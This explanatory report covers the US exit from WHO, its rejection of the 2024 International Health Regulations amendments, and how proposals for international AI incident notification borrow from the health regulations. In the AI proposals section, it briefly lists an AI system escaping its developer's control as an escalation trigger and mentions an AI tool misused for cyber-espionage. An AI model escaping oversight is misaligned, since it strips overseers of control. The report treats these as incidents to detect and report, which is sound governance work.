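# The US withdrawal from WHO and rejection of the 2024 health regulations, and what they imply for AI emergency notification

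## What are WHO and the International Health Regulations, and why copy them for AI?

The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, is the United Nations agency for health. One of its jobs is to run the system through which governments warn each other of dangerous outbreaks. The International Health Regulations (IHR) set the rules for that system and bind nearly every country. In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it was leaving WHO, and in July 2025 it rejected the 2024 amendments to the regulations. Both decisions are relevant to AI because several groups of researchers want governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and some of them have modeled their proposals on the health regulations.

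### Who runs WHO and who pays for it

WHO's member states meet once a year as the World Health Assembly, which sets the budget and makes the organisation's binding decisions. A smaller Executive Board prepares the Assembly's work, and a Director-General heads the permanent staff.

Every WHO member owes fixed dues, which WHO calls assessed contributions. According to WHO's *Assessed contributions*, the United Nations calculates each state's share mainly from its gross domestic product, and the Assembly approves the scale every two years. Dues are predictable, but WHO says they cover less than 20% of its total budget. The rest comes from voluntary contributions by states, other UN bodies, foundations and companies. In 2022–2023, donors tied 87% of the voluntary money to particular programmes and deadlines, and left WHO free to spend only 6.6% as it saw fit.

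WHO therefore has rather little money that it can move to where it is most needed, and a large donor can shrink its work by not giving. To address this weakness, member states agreed in 2022 to raise their dues in steps until the dues cover half of the core budget, by 2030–2031 at the latest. Meanwhile, WHO has had to cut its planned budget for 2026–2027 by 22%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

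### What the regulations ask of states

The regulations date from 1951, when they were called the International Sanitary Regulations. The current base text dates from 2005, after the SARS epidemic, according to *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* (2024), a brief from the American health-policy research group KFF. The regulations are legally binding because WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt rules against the international spread of disease, and those rules bind every state that does not reject them by a deadline. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, they cover 196 states: 194 WHO members, plus Liechtenstein and the Holy See.

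Each of these states must be able to detect, assess, report and respond to health threats. The duty to report covers natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate releases. Each state must also name a focal point, a national office that WHO can reach at any hour. In return, WHO maintains a global early-warning service, coordinates the international response and helps countries that ask for support. The regulations also aim to keep health measures from interfering with travel and trade more than necessary. This helps encourage reporting, because a government that expects its neighbours to close their borders at the first rumour has a strong reason to keep quiet.

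### One alert, step by step

Suppose a hospital in a port city admits a dozen patients with severe pneumonia, and its laboratory cannot match the virus to anything known.

The country's health officials first assess the event using four questions from an annex to the regulations: is it serious, is it unusual or unexpected, could it spread across borders, and could it lead other countries to restrict travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, the country must report the event to WHO. Here, the answer to the first two is yes. Smallpox, wild-type polio, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS must always be reported, without this test. Officials do not need to know the cause of the illness, which is usually still unknown at this stage.

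The focal point must then notify WHO within 24 hours after officials have assessed the event. The assessment may come well after the first patient fell ill, so a ministry that is slow to assess will also be slow to report. A focal point can include several offices. In 2024, KFF described the American one as three parts of the federal health department: an operations centre that watches for messages around the clock, an office that assesses events, and a third that authorises formal notices to WHO.

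WHO may hear of the pneumonia cluster before any notice arrives, because its staff also follow press reports and other unofficial sources. They then ask the focal point for verification, meaning information from the state that confirms what is happening on its territory. Article 10 of the regulations gives the state 24 hours for a first reply. A government's silence therefore doesn't necessarily prevent WHO from learning of an outbreak.

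WHO then tells other states, at first in confidence, what they need to know to protect themselves, which is the main purpose of the arrangement. Laboratories elsewhere learn what to test for, and hospitals learn which symptoms to take seriously.

For a few events, the Director-General can go further and declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), after hearing an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The event must pose a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and potentially require a coordinated international response. The 2024 amendments added a higher grade, the "pandemic emergency", for communicable diseases that spread widely, threaten to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, for instance on screening travellers. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the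 International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces the legal text, which defines these recommendations as "non-binding advice".

States have a legal duty to report, but WHO cannot compel them to, and a government that hides an outbreak faces no fine. According to KFF, WHO has no means of enforcing the regulations inside a country. The 2024 amendments created a committee of states to look after implementation, but it can only make recommendations and works in a "non-punitive" manner. The system relies on inducements instead. A state that reports can get help, receives warnings from everyone else, and knows that WHO may find out anyway.

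### What an AI notification regime would be

In this report, an AI notification regime is an arrangement under which states must promptly tell other states, or a central body, about serious AI incidents. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh's preview of research at the think tank IAPS, offers a workable definition of "incident": a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, is compromised, is misused or behaves unexpectedly, and so endangers life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

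Their examples show why prompt warning would be useful. In one, thieves steal the weights of a powerful model (the numerical values that anyone who has them can copy and use to run it) and spread them across the world's networks. In another, a compromised AI system attacks critical infrastructure in several countries at once. Other governments would want to know early enough to protect their own systems and help contain the damage. They would also want to know if an incident was a malfunction, so that nobody mistook it for an attack.

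Existing AI reporting rules mostly require companies to report to public authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The European Union's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to regulators. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed a stricter American version, with notice to a government agency within 24 hours, modelled on domestic rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Rules like these could give a government the facts for an international alert, but they don't oblige it to send one.

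### The proposals that borrow from the health regulations

The most detailed proposal is *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026). It reviews incident rules from health, disaster relief, cybersecurity, finance, nuclear safety, aviation and heavy industry, and calls the IHR the most mature international incident-notification regime. It finds that the IHR address four problems any such regime has to solve: what event triggers an alert, how officials test for it, how fast the notice must go out, and how sure anyone must be about the cause.

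Their own test runs through eight criteria in order. An assessor first asks whether AI was a causal factor, and keeps uncertain cases in play while the evidence comes in, much as the health regulations do with an unidentified disease. The authors exclude no field of use at the next step, not even the military. Then come three triggers that call for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm:

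- expert-level help from an AI system with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- theft of the weights of a model that could do serious damage in the wrong hands
- an AI system that has escaped its developer's control

These resemble the four diseases that are exempt from the ordinary assessment. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a short companion piece, Gomez and Machado explain that speed matters because there is little time to intervene and no single actor can see the whole path from the event to the harm. SB 53 illustrates the problem with requiring harm first. It counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, and the company that notices the theft is poorly placed to know whether it has.

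If no immediate trigger applies, the assessor checks whether the event is part of a wider pattern and whether the harm reaches either of the top two levels on a five-level scale. If the harm is below those levels, the event can still be escalated if it spreads across borders and needs international coordination to contain, or if it causes irreversible damage with consequences for other countries. Escalation mobilises an international response. A near miss that exposes a weakness other developers may share leads to an alert, which offers information or support. The third possible outcome is no action.

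Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented incidents. They classified five as escalations, two as alerts and three as requiring no action. One escalation was a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries. One alert was an exposed database on the agent platform Moltbook, which contained about 1.5 million access tokens. The sample is small, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some incidents differently. Still, the exercise showed that developers may not detect every incident themselves. Anthropic caught the espionage campaign, but a Russian influence operation left no trace in any developer's systems, and intelligence services, journalists and outside auditors had to find it.

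That difficulty bears on who would send an alert, which the paper does not settle. It treats developers and public incident databases as the most likely places for an incident to come to light, but leaves institutional responsibilities for later work. It names no AI counterpart to the national focal point, which sends the alert in the health system, or to WHO, which receives it. In effect, the paper redesigns only the first step of the health sequence, the assessment.

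A second proposal starts with the body that would receive alerts. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) came from a programme co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It calls for a United Nations AI platform, mandated by the General Assembly, to share information about cross-border risks and coordinate emergencies. It names the IHR's emergency framework as one of several models. States would take on duties gradually, through conventions. The report sets no threshold for an alert. It cites the IHR Emergency Committee as the precedent for joint measures such as halting the deployment of an AI model or freezing financial flows, but that committee only gives advice, and the recommendations that follow a health emergency are not binding.

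Karson and Koh propose a less demanding arrangement, a voluntary channel between two governments with no central body. They draw on lessons from public health, nuclear weapons and cybersecurity. In one version, the US State Department and China's foreign ministry would exchange the notices, each supported by a technical agency. This falls short of a notification regime as defined above because neither government would have to send anything, but it may be easier to achieve.

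### Is anything of the kind in force?

No multilateral regime appears to oblige states to warn each other about AI incidents. In April 2026 Gomez and colleagues found no operational criteria anywhere for deciding when an AI incident should move from national handling to international coordination. The nearest multilateral instrument is probably the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which offers governments 29 criteria for describing an incident. Countries may adopt and adapt the framework, but it doesn't oblige them to alert anyone. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has suggested that the UN's office for digital technology could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents, but this is still only a suggestion. The United States and China agreed on a bilateral channel for AI incidents in September 2026.

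Those two countries are also where developers build the most capable models. Many of the incidents that warrant an international alert would therefore start or first be discovered there, and other governments would depend on what Washington or Beijing chose to share. The health regulations also depend on what states are willing to report, and the United States, one of their most important members, has now weakened its commitment by leaving WHO and rejecting the 2024 amendments.

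## Has the United States left WHO?

The United States has left WHO in practice, but probably not in law. Its government has stopped paying WHO, brought its staff home and stopped attending meetings, and it regards its membership as having ended on 22 January 2026. But when it joined in 1948, it reserved a right to withdraw on the condition that it paid its dues, and it has not paid them. The other members have not accepted the exit, and in May 2026 they put the United States on a list of members that stand to lose their votes over unpaid dues.

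### From the first notice to the declared exit

President Donald Trump first tried to take the United States out of WHO during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 he suspended American funding and ordered a review of WHO's work (*Trump Administration Submits Notice of U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, *American Journal of International Law*, 2020). He accused the organisation of favouring China and mishandling the pandemic, and a month later he threatened to reconsider American membership unless WHO made major reforms. His government gave formal notice of withdrawal on 6 July 2020, to take effect a year later.

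Joe Biden retracted the notice on 20 January 2021, the day he became president, in a letter that the United Nations' *United States of America* (2021) reproduces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the United States had paid $58.3 million of an estimated $120.5 million in dues for fiscal year 2020, and in September 2020 the State Department announced that it would put no more of that year's money towards them. Had the notice stood, WHO's members might have had to decide in 2021 whether a country can legally leave while it still owes dues.

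Trump restarted the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, by signing Executive Order 14155. On 22 January his government notified the UN Secretary-General, who, as depositary of WHO's Constitution, keeps the treaty's records and passes on notices from its parties. The Secretary-General told the other parties on 23 January. His notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), gives 22 January 2026 as the date the exit would take effect.

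In practice, the United States broke with WHO well before the year was up. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the government ended all funding, recalled its staff and contractors from WHO's offices worldwide, stopped or suspended hundreds of joint activities, and left WHO's committees and technical groups. On 22 January 2026, HHS and the State Department declared the withdrawal complete. There may still be small exceptions. *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that American government scientists took part in WHO's 2025 consultation on the seasonal flu vaccine, and that a senior official suggested this limited contact might continue.

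Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. complained that WHO would not hand over the US flag outside its headquarters on the grounds that it had not approved the withdrawal.

### The official reasons

The administration's main complaint is about WHO's handling of COVID-19. HHS accused WHO of declaring an emergency too late, of praising China's response despite evidence that China had under-reported cases, and of being slow to accept that the virus spread through the air and from people without symptoms. It also accused WHO of refusing to reform and of lacking independence from its member states. Rubio and Kennedy were harsher, describing an agenda "driven by nations hostile to American interests". Officials also objected to the American share of the costs and to WHO never having had an American Director-General.

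WHO (2026) replied that it regretted the decision and said it made both the United States and the world less safe. It stood by its handling of the pandemic but conceded that no organisation or government had got everything right.

Some of the criticism has substance. *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO* (Stobbe and Shastri, Associated Press, 2026) reports that WHO at one point advised people against wearing masks, and that it waited until 2024 to officially reverse its position that the virus was not airborne. Peter Singer, a former adviser to WHO's Director-General, has argued that some of its pandemic decisions seem to have reduced trust in the organization, even where they were scientifically defensible.

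The complaint about money is a weaker reason to leave. By HHS's figures, the United States paid an average of $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions. More than four-fifths of the money was therefore voluntary, and the United States could have cut that part without leaving. The gap between US and Chinese dues was also already closing. A draft scale that WHO published in February 2025 raised China's share from about 15% to 20% for 2026–2028, compared with 22% for the United States.

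The exit can be valid even if these reasons are poor, because the right to withdraw that Congress reserved in 1948 does not require a good reason.

### A constitution with no exit clause

WHO's Constitution, adopted in 1946, contains no procedure for leaving. Its drafters deliberately omitted one because they thought an organisation for fighting disease had to include every country. They foresaw one exception, for a country that could not accept a later amendment to the Constitution.

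Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The international lawyer Giulia Bosi applied this test in Völkerrechtsblog's *Can the US Leave the WHO?* (2026). She found that the drafters accepted withdrawal only in the case of an unacceptable amendment and appear to have meant to exclude it otherwise.

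WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, came to the same conclusion in a report to the Executive Board in January 2026. He relied on Article 56, the drafting history, and WHO's refusal to accept the withdrawal of seven Soviet-bloc states in 1949 and 1950.

The drafters discussed withdrawal but provided for only one case, a country leaving over an amendment, which makes an unstated general right to withdraw hard to find. A state might argue that allowing for this case shows they did not think of membership as permanent, and that they simply never considered other cases. Argentina, which gave notice in March 2025, has to rely on such a general right. The United States needs it only as a fallback, if it cannot use the special right that it obtained when it joined.

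### What Congress wrote in 1948

WHO's constitution has no exit clause, which worried Congress when it voted on membership. In the joint resolution, still in force as the U.S. Code's *Withdrawal from Organization on one-year notice* (1948), the United States therefore "reserves its right to withdraw from the Organization on a one-year notice", provided that its financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year".

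President Harry Truman made the US acceptance of WHO's Constitution subject to the right to withdraw, and the first World Health Assembly approved that acceptance unanimously. If he had not done so, the right would have been a purely American rule. No other member has such a right. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, considers the US right indisputable as long as the United States meets its conditions.

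The dispute is about what the proviso requires. Tedros asked the member states whether the United States must pay before it can leave, and which year is the "current fiscal year".

On one reading, payment is a condition of leaving, so the United States remains a member until it pays. On the other, the United States made two separate commitments, to give a year's notice and to pay what it owed. The notice would then be enough to end its membership, though it would still owe the money. The wording gives the second reading some support, since Congress did not write that the United States must pay *before* it leaves. This reading also fits the administration's position. An official told the Associated Press that the United States had no obligation to pay before withdrawing, but gave no legal argument.

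The first reading is stronger, and Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026) makes the fullest case for it. "Provided, however" is a natural way to limit the right that comes just before it, and Congress would have had little need to mention the dues here if it meant only that the United States should pay its debts. The legislative history also supports this reading. At a hearing in July 1947, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained that withdrawal "includes an obligation to pay our assessments" for the year of leaving, so that the United States would not abruptly upset WHO's finances. The United States stopped all payments when it announced its exit, which is what he had wanted to avoid.

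UN officials had also described payment as a condition of withdrawal before the present dispute. In July 2020 the UN spokesman said the Assembly had accepted American membership with "certain conditions" for an eventual withdrawal (Nhan Dan, *US has notified UN chief of withdrawal from WHO*, 2020). In February 2025 WHO's budget staff called payment "a condition of withdrawal". A year later Tedros was more cautious and left the question to the member states.

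It is harder to tell whether the "current fiscal year" means 2025, when the United States gave notice, or 2026, when the notice was to take effect. The chairman's remark about the year "in which we withdraw" seems to favour 2026. The senators may not have noticed the ambiguity, because their first draft required only 90 days' notice, so notice and exit would often have fallen in the same year. It is also unclear whether the proviso covers older debts or only that year's dues. These uncertainties make no difference for now, because the United States has not paid its dues for 2025 or 2026.

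WHO's website describes the American notification as "pending consideration" by its governing bodies. Some official records nonetheless list the exit as settled. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Constitution of the World Health Organisation*, for example, gives 22 January 2026 as the date American membership ended. But the Dutch government made that entry in February 2025, when nobody could know whether the United States would pay, so it is evidence that the United States gave notice, not that it validly left.

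### How much does the United States owe?

Three different figures for the debt are in circulation, and news reports attribute all of them to WHO or its officials:

- About $133 million. Just Security breaks this down into just over $3 million for 2023 and $65 million each for 2024 and 2025.
- $260.6 million, or $130.3 million each for 2024 and 2025. Cullinan (2026), in *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*, and Fletcher both use this figure.
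- $278 million to $280 million for the same two years. Michigan Public (2026) carried the lower number in January 2026, and Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026) gave the higher one in May.

WHO's draft tables of dues support the $260.6 million figure over the $133 million one. The amounts listed for other countries imply total dues of about $574 million for 2025. The US share of 22% would be about $126 million, so two unpaid years would come to roughly $250 million. The same tables imply a US bill of about $150 million for 2026, whereas Just Security gives $77 million, again about half.

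The most likely explanation is that WHO bills its larger members half in US dollars and half in Swiss francs, and that the lowest figure counts only the dollar half. The franc rose against the dollar in 2025, which would explain how a debt of $260.6 million could have grown to nearly $280 million. This is an inference from the numbers, but it accounts for all three figures. The best estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is therefore $260 million to $280 million, depending on the exchange rate. If the United States is still a member, it also owes its unpaid dues for 2026.

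### Could the president leave without Congress?

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, argues that Trump overstepped his authority under American law. Because the United States joined WHO through an act of Congress, Gostin says, leaving should require another.

The 1948 resolution gives the president a reasonable answer. In it, Congress reserved the right to withdraw to "the United States", without requiring a second vote. But a president who relies on that permission must also accept its terms. Jerving (2026), in *Can the US formally withdraw from WHO without paying its debts?*, quotes the narrower objection that Trump "has not abided by that requirement". This objection is harder to rebut than Gostin's because it doesn't depend on a general theory of how the president and Congress share power over treaties.

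Even if an American court agreed, its ruling would not settle the matter in Geneva. The World Health Assembly decides questions about WHO's Constitution.

### How WHO's members responded

WHO began planning for the loss of American money within weeks of the notice. In February 2025 its staff drew up dues for the next budget without the American share of 22%, and did not spread that share among other members. They left it out whether or not the United States still owed it, and WHO kept its legal claim to the money.

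The member states took longer to respond. The Executive Board met from 2 to 7 February 2026 to consider Tedros's report and was supposed to advise the Assembly on what to do. Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026) reported that Israel was the only one of the Board's 34 members to comment on the American exit. Ratopati's *WHO Executive Board Sidesteps US Declaration to Withdraw from Organization* reported that Israel's ambassador argued the withdrawal had taken effect on 22 January. The Board made no decision, which spared governments an awkward choice between telling Washington that it was still a member and giving up WHO's best argument for being paid.

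The Assembly dealt with the matter indirectly. WHO's Constitution lets the Assembly suspend a member's vote over unpaid dues, and by long practice it considers doing so once the debt reaches two full years of dues. On 21 May 2026, one of the Assembly's two main committees agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the dues for 2024 and 2025 remain unpaid. Nine developing countries were on the same list, which the committee approved by consensus without any delegate mentioning the United States.

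Burci called the decision politically and legally "consequential" because only a member can lose its vote. In his view, WHO has not accepted the withdrawal, and the United States remains a member until it pays. His inference is sound, but the Assembly did not state this conclusion. It adopted a routine measure on unpaid dues and answered neither of the questions Tedros had raised, so a later Assembly could still decide that the United States left in January 2026.

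The penalty is also unlikely to change American behaviour, because a government that wants to leave has little use for a vote. The United States had already stayed away from the 2026 Assembly, its first absence according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. WHO also cannot force it to pay. Members of an AI notification regime could likewise refuse to recognise a government's exit, but they could not make that government send an alert.

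### Inactive members, from the Soviet bloc to Argentina

WHO has been in a similar position before. In 1949 and 1950 the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Belorussia, Bulgaria, Romania, Albania and Czechoslovakia announced that they no longer considered themselves members. WHO did not accept that they had left and classed them as "inactive members". All seven had returned by 1956 without having to reapply, and the Assembly asked only for a token payment towards the years they had missed.

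Argentina's case shows that this approach is still in use. Its government notified the United Nations on 17 March 2025 that it would leave a year later. Tedros advised that the notice "should not be accepted as effective". The Executive Board nevertheless forwarded a draft, proposed by Argentina and co-sponsored by Israel, that would have had the Assembly "formally acknowledge" the withdrawal, according to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* (2026). Australia and Switzerland wanted more legal analysis first. At the Assembly, Paraguay proposed recognising the exit, while a group led by Norway wanted to leave Argentina's status open.

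Accounts differ on whether the World Health Assembly recognized Argentina's withdrawal. *Making Argentina Less Safe* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's centre for health law, says the Assembly formally acknowledged it, but Sassmannshausen's *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reports that it did not.

The text of the decision, adopted by consensus on 22 May 2026, supports Sassmannshausen more than the Petrie-Flom Center. The Assembly "noted" Argentina's letter, which means it confirmed that the letter had arrived. It said that it would always welcome the country's cooperation and resolved that "it is not considered that any further action at this stage is desirable". It did not use "recognise" or "formally acknowledge", although delegates had drafts containing both terms. But the Assembly did not reject the withdrawal either, and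 Bolivia and Chile said that they respected Argentina's decision.

The wording was deliberate. According to BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026), an AFP report, the Assembly used exactly the language it had used for the Soviet bloc in 1950. Argentina is therefore probably an inactive member too. Sigrid Kranawetter, the WHO official in charge of its governing bodies, avoided the word "withdrawal", which she considered legally incorrect. She said that a sovereign state may stop taking part whenever it likes, but that this does not end its membership.

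Unlike Argentina, the United States has a recognised right to leave WHO. It could probably complete its exit by paying what it owes, whereas no payment would make Argentina's notice valid. Until the United States completes its exit, Just Security expects WHO to treat it as an inactive member, like Argentina.

Whether the United States has legally left WHO would matter most to a future American government that wanted to return. If the United States never legally left, that government could resume its seat and negotiate over the arrears, as the Soviet-bloc states did. If the exit was valid, it would have to join again and might need Congress's approval. The answer also affects US obligations under the International Health Regulations, since the United States became bound by them as a member of WHO.

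## Which health rules did the United States reject, and which still bind it?

The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations but not the regulations themselves. The earlier text requires countries to report dangerous outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them, and the rejected amendments barely change that duty. The earlier text clearly binds the United States if it is still a WHO member. It probably does even if the country has left, though nobody with authority has settled that point.

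### How silence counts as consent

Most treaties bind a country only once it has ratified them. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025 under Article 19 of the WHO Constitution, is a treaty of this kind. It needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, and the United States can stay out of it by doing nothing.

Articles 21 and 22 give the World Health Assembly a faster way to make rules. Article 21 lets it adopt regulations on a short list of subjects, including quarantine and other procedures to stop disease from crossing borders. Under Article 22, these regulations take effect for every member after due notice, unless a member tells the Director-General within a set period that it rejects them or has reservations. The same opt-out rule covers amendments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*.

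The drafters of the original 1951 regulations wanted rules that could keep pace with medicine and transport. They hoped to escape the old "cumbrous procedure of special international conferences and ratifications" (quoted in Phelan and Gostin, *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, 2025).

Under Article 61 of the regulations, a state that rejects an amendment in time remains bound by the old text and need not give a reason. Rejecting only part of a package of amendments is harder, because Article 62 treats a partial rejection as a reservation. The reservation must be compatible with the object and purpose of the regulations, and other states have three months to object. If a third of them object and the reserving state does not withdraw it, the Assembly can refuse the reservation by majority vote.

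Article 63 lets a state withdraw its rejection of an amendment at any time. If the amendment is already in force elsewhere, it takes effect for that state as soon as the Director-General receives notice of the withdrawal. A future American government could accept the 2024 amendments this way, and according to KFF, it would not need a vote in Congress.

### Why the deadline fell on 19 July 2025

The Director-General formally notified states of the 2024 amendments on 19 September 2024. Article 59 gave states ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject them. The amendments entered into force for states that had not rejected them on 19 September 2025, twelve months after the notification.

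These periods were new. States previously had 18 months to reject an amendment and 24 months before it took effect, and some accounts from 2024 still give the old figures. The Assembly shortened both periods in a small set of amendments in 2022, which took effect on 31 May 2024, one day before the Assembly adopted the larger package. Under the old timetable, the United States could have waited until March 2026 to reject that package, two months after the date it says it left WHO.

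President Trump's executive order of January 2025 had already directed the Secretary of State to stop negotiating the amendments, although the negotiations had ended the previous June. It also declared that steps taken to carry them out would have "no binding force" on the United States. But as Phelan and Gostin pointed out, the order did not expressly direct anyone to notify the Director-General. A president's declaration at home does not count as a rejection under the opt-out rule.

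The American mission in Geneva sent the required notice, and WHO received it on 17 July, two days before the deadline. The notice rejects the whole package of amendments in a few lines and gives no reasons. Kennedy and Rubio announced the decision the next day, citing sovereignty and civil liberties. The rejection broke no rule, as the World Health Assembly had recognised the right of states to reject the amendments in the resolution that adopted them.

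HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) warned that if the United States did not reject the amendments, they would become binding "regardless of the United States' withdrawal from the WHO". The amendments took effect in September 2025, and even by its own account the United States was a WHO member until 22 January 2026, so the warning was correct for at least those four months. Whether the amendments would have continued to bind it after January depends on whether a country that leaves WHO is still bound by the regulations.

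### What the 2024 amendments change

The best-known change is the "pandemic emergency", a grade of alert above an ordinary international emergency. It places no extra duties on states under the regulations, and *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, calls it "merely a signaling device". The Pandemic Agreement could attach consequences to the new grade, but only for states that ratify it.

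Every state must also name a national IHR authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations at home. One office may serve as both this authority and the existing focal point. Some critics considered the new authority redundant, but Phelan and Gostin see some value in making a named body responsible for a country's preparations, separately from its reporting.

The new implementation committee can only advise, and will meet at least every two years. A new Coordinating Financial Mechanism is meant to identify gaps in funding and help developing countries obtain money from existing sources. Many of those countries had asked for a new fund instead. States also agree to maintain or increase their own spending, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources".

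The provisions on health products go further. During an international emergency, WHO must now help states get vaccines, medicines, tests and other health products according to need, and work to remove barriers to access. WHO has most of these duties, but states must support it, engage with manufacturers and make available relevant terms of their research agreements, again within the limits of their laws and resources.

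The 2024 amendments also let countries issue vaccination certificates and other health documents digitally as well as on paper. The capacities each state must build now include access to health services and communication with the public about risks, including how to deal with misinformation. The regulations now name "equity and solidarity" among their principles.

### How little of this concerns the duty to notify

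Phelan and Gostin conclude that the amendments do not alter the obligation to notify WHO of events that may be an international emergency. Gostin served on the committee that reviewed the proposed amendments, so he is not a detached observer, but the amended text largely supports this conclusion. It keeps the same 24-hour limit and four-question test.

One small exception is polio. The old list of diseases that states must always report includes it only when wild poliovirus is the cause, while the new list also covers circulating strains derived from the vaccine. A state on the old text must report a case caused by one of those strains only if the case passes the ordinary test.

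The amendments also require states to run the test on any cluster of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause. This is clearly a response to COVID-19, but it adds little, because a cluster like the one in the port-city example would already have required an assessment.

Other edits strengthen the wording without creating firm duties. A state now "should" keep WHO informed about an event that falls short of the threshold or that officials know too little to judge; the old text said "may". If a state refuses WHO's offer to help assess a serious event, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other governments, where the old text again said "may". Phelan and Gostin note that negotiators avoided "shall" because governments knew the value of early warning but were reluctant to accept new binding requirements.

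The US rejection is therefore weak evidence that Washington objects to reporting outbreaks as such, because the 2024 amendments it rejected were mostly about money, medical products and administration. Proposals for AI alerts draw mainly on the notification rules, which the amendments left almost unchanged.

### Washington's part in writing the amendments

The process that led to the amendments began with an American proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Proposals to Amend the International Health Regulations* (2024), the United States introduced its amendments at a session of WHO's Executive Board in January 2022, and forty other members joined it. When the Assembly considered the American text that May, governments could agree only on the shorter deadlines, so they set up a working group to negotiate the rest. Other states and regional groups submitted their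 own proposals, and the working group received more than 300 in all.

The United States was one of the group's vice-chairs. According to KFF, it mainly wanted clearer triggers for early warning with more than one level of alert, faster information sharing, better use of public sources by WHO, and a mechanism to improve compliance. It got some of this. The pandemic emergency adds a level of alert, but at the top of the scale, and members rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events short of an international emergency. The United States and the European Union also wanted a more pointed compliance mechanism than the advisory committee that was agreed, which followed a model from WHO's African members.

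American negotiators also successfully opposed a new fund. They wanted the Assembly to decide on the amendments without waiting for the Pandemic Agreement, which was still far from finished, and the Assembly adopted the package by consensus on 1 June 2024. Health Secretary Xavier Becerra welcomed it as a way to "hold countries accountable" and stop outbreaks before they reached Americans. The US delegation added that Congress would keep its discretion over funding.

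*The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* judges that the adopted amendments were weaker on implementation than the American proposals, but imposed none of the substantive obligations on financing and equity that Washington opposed. Republican senators had objected to the amendments a month before their adoption. HHS led the American delegation in the negotiations. Thirteen months after the adoption, under a new administration, the same department announced that the United States rejected the same text.

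### Does the older text still bind the United States?

The United States accepted the 2005 regulations in December 2006, and they took effect for it in July 2007. It did not reject the minor amendments of 2014, on yellow fever certificates, or those of 2022, on deadlines, so the "2005 text" that applies to it includes both.

The United States also attached conditions to its acceptance, and these still apply. In a reservation, it said it would carry out its obligations in line with American federalism, so where the states have jurisdiction, the federal government will only recommend action to them. It also declared that it considers the duty to notify to cover accidental and deliberate releases of biological, chemical and radioactive materials, as well as natural outbreaks. But it does not consider itself obliged to report a health risk abroad if this would undermine its armed forces' ability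 to operate. Iran objected that the United States was putting its national interests above its obligations. The European Union's members responded more mildly, declaring that they understood the reservation not to call those obligations into question.

If the United States is still a WHO member, as it probably is, the older text binds it, subject to those conditions. Rejecting an amendment leaves the existing rules in force, so the United States keeps all its duties to assess, report and verify outbreaks. The regulations give members no procedure for withdrawing from them, so it could not end these duties simply by announcing that it had.

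Now suppose that it validly left on 22 January 2026. No provision says what happens to the obligations of a departing member.

One can reasonably argue that the regulations stop binding the United States once it leaves WHO. The United States never ratified them as a separate treaty. They bound it because WHO's Constitution makes regulations binding on members, and a state that is no longer party to the Constitution might reasonably say that the obligation has lost its legal basis.

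The argument that the regulations still bind the United States is somewhat stronger. They have their own list of parties, which has long included two states outside WHO, Liechtenstein and the Holy See, so a state can be bound without being a member. The regulations also state the goal of universal application, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule that a state automatically stops being a party when it leaves WHO. Phelan and Gostin distinguish WHO membership from being a party to the regulations. In their view, the United States is a party because it was a member when the regulations entered into force, and outside WHO it is most comparable to a non-member that remains a party.

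If this is right, the United States would have to leave the regulations separately. Article 64 allows a party that is not a WHO member to withdraw on six months' notice. Its drafters seem to have meant states that never joined WHO, but the wording could also cover a former member. The United States does not appear to have sent such a notice. A state that withdraws must return to the earlier health agreements to which it was party. Phelan and Gostin say that for the United States these are the 1969 regulations, which in their final years covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

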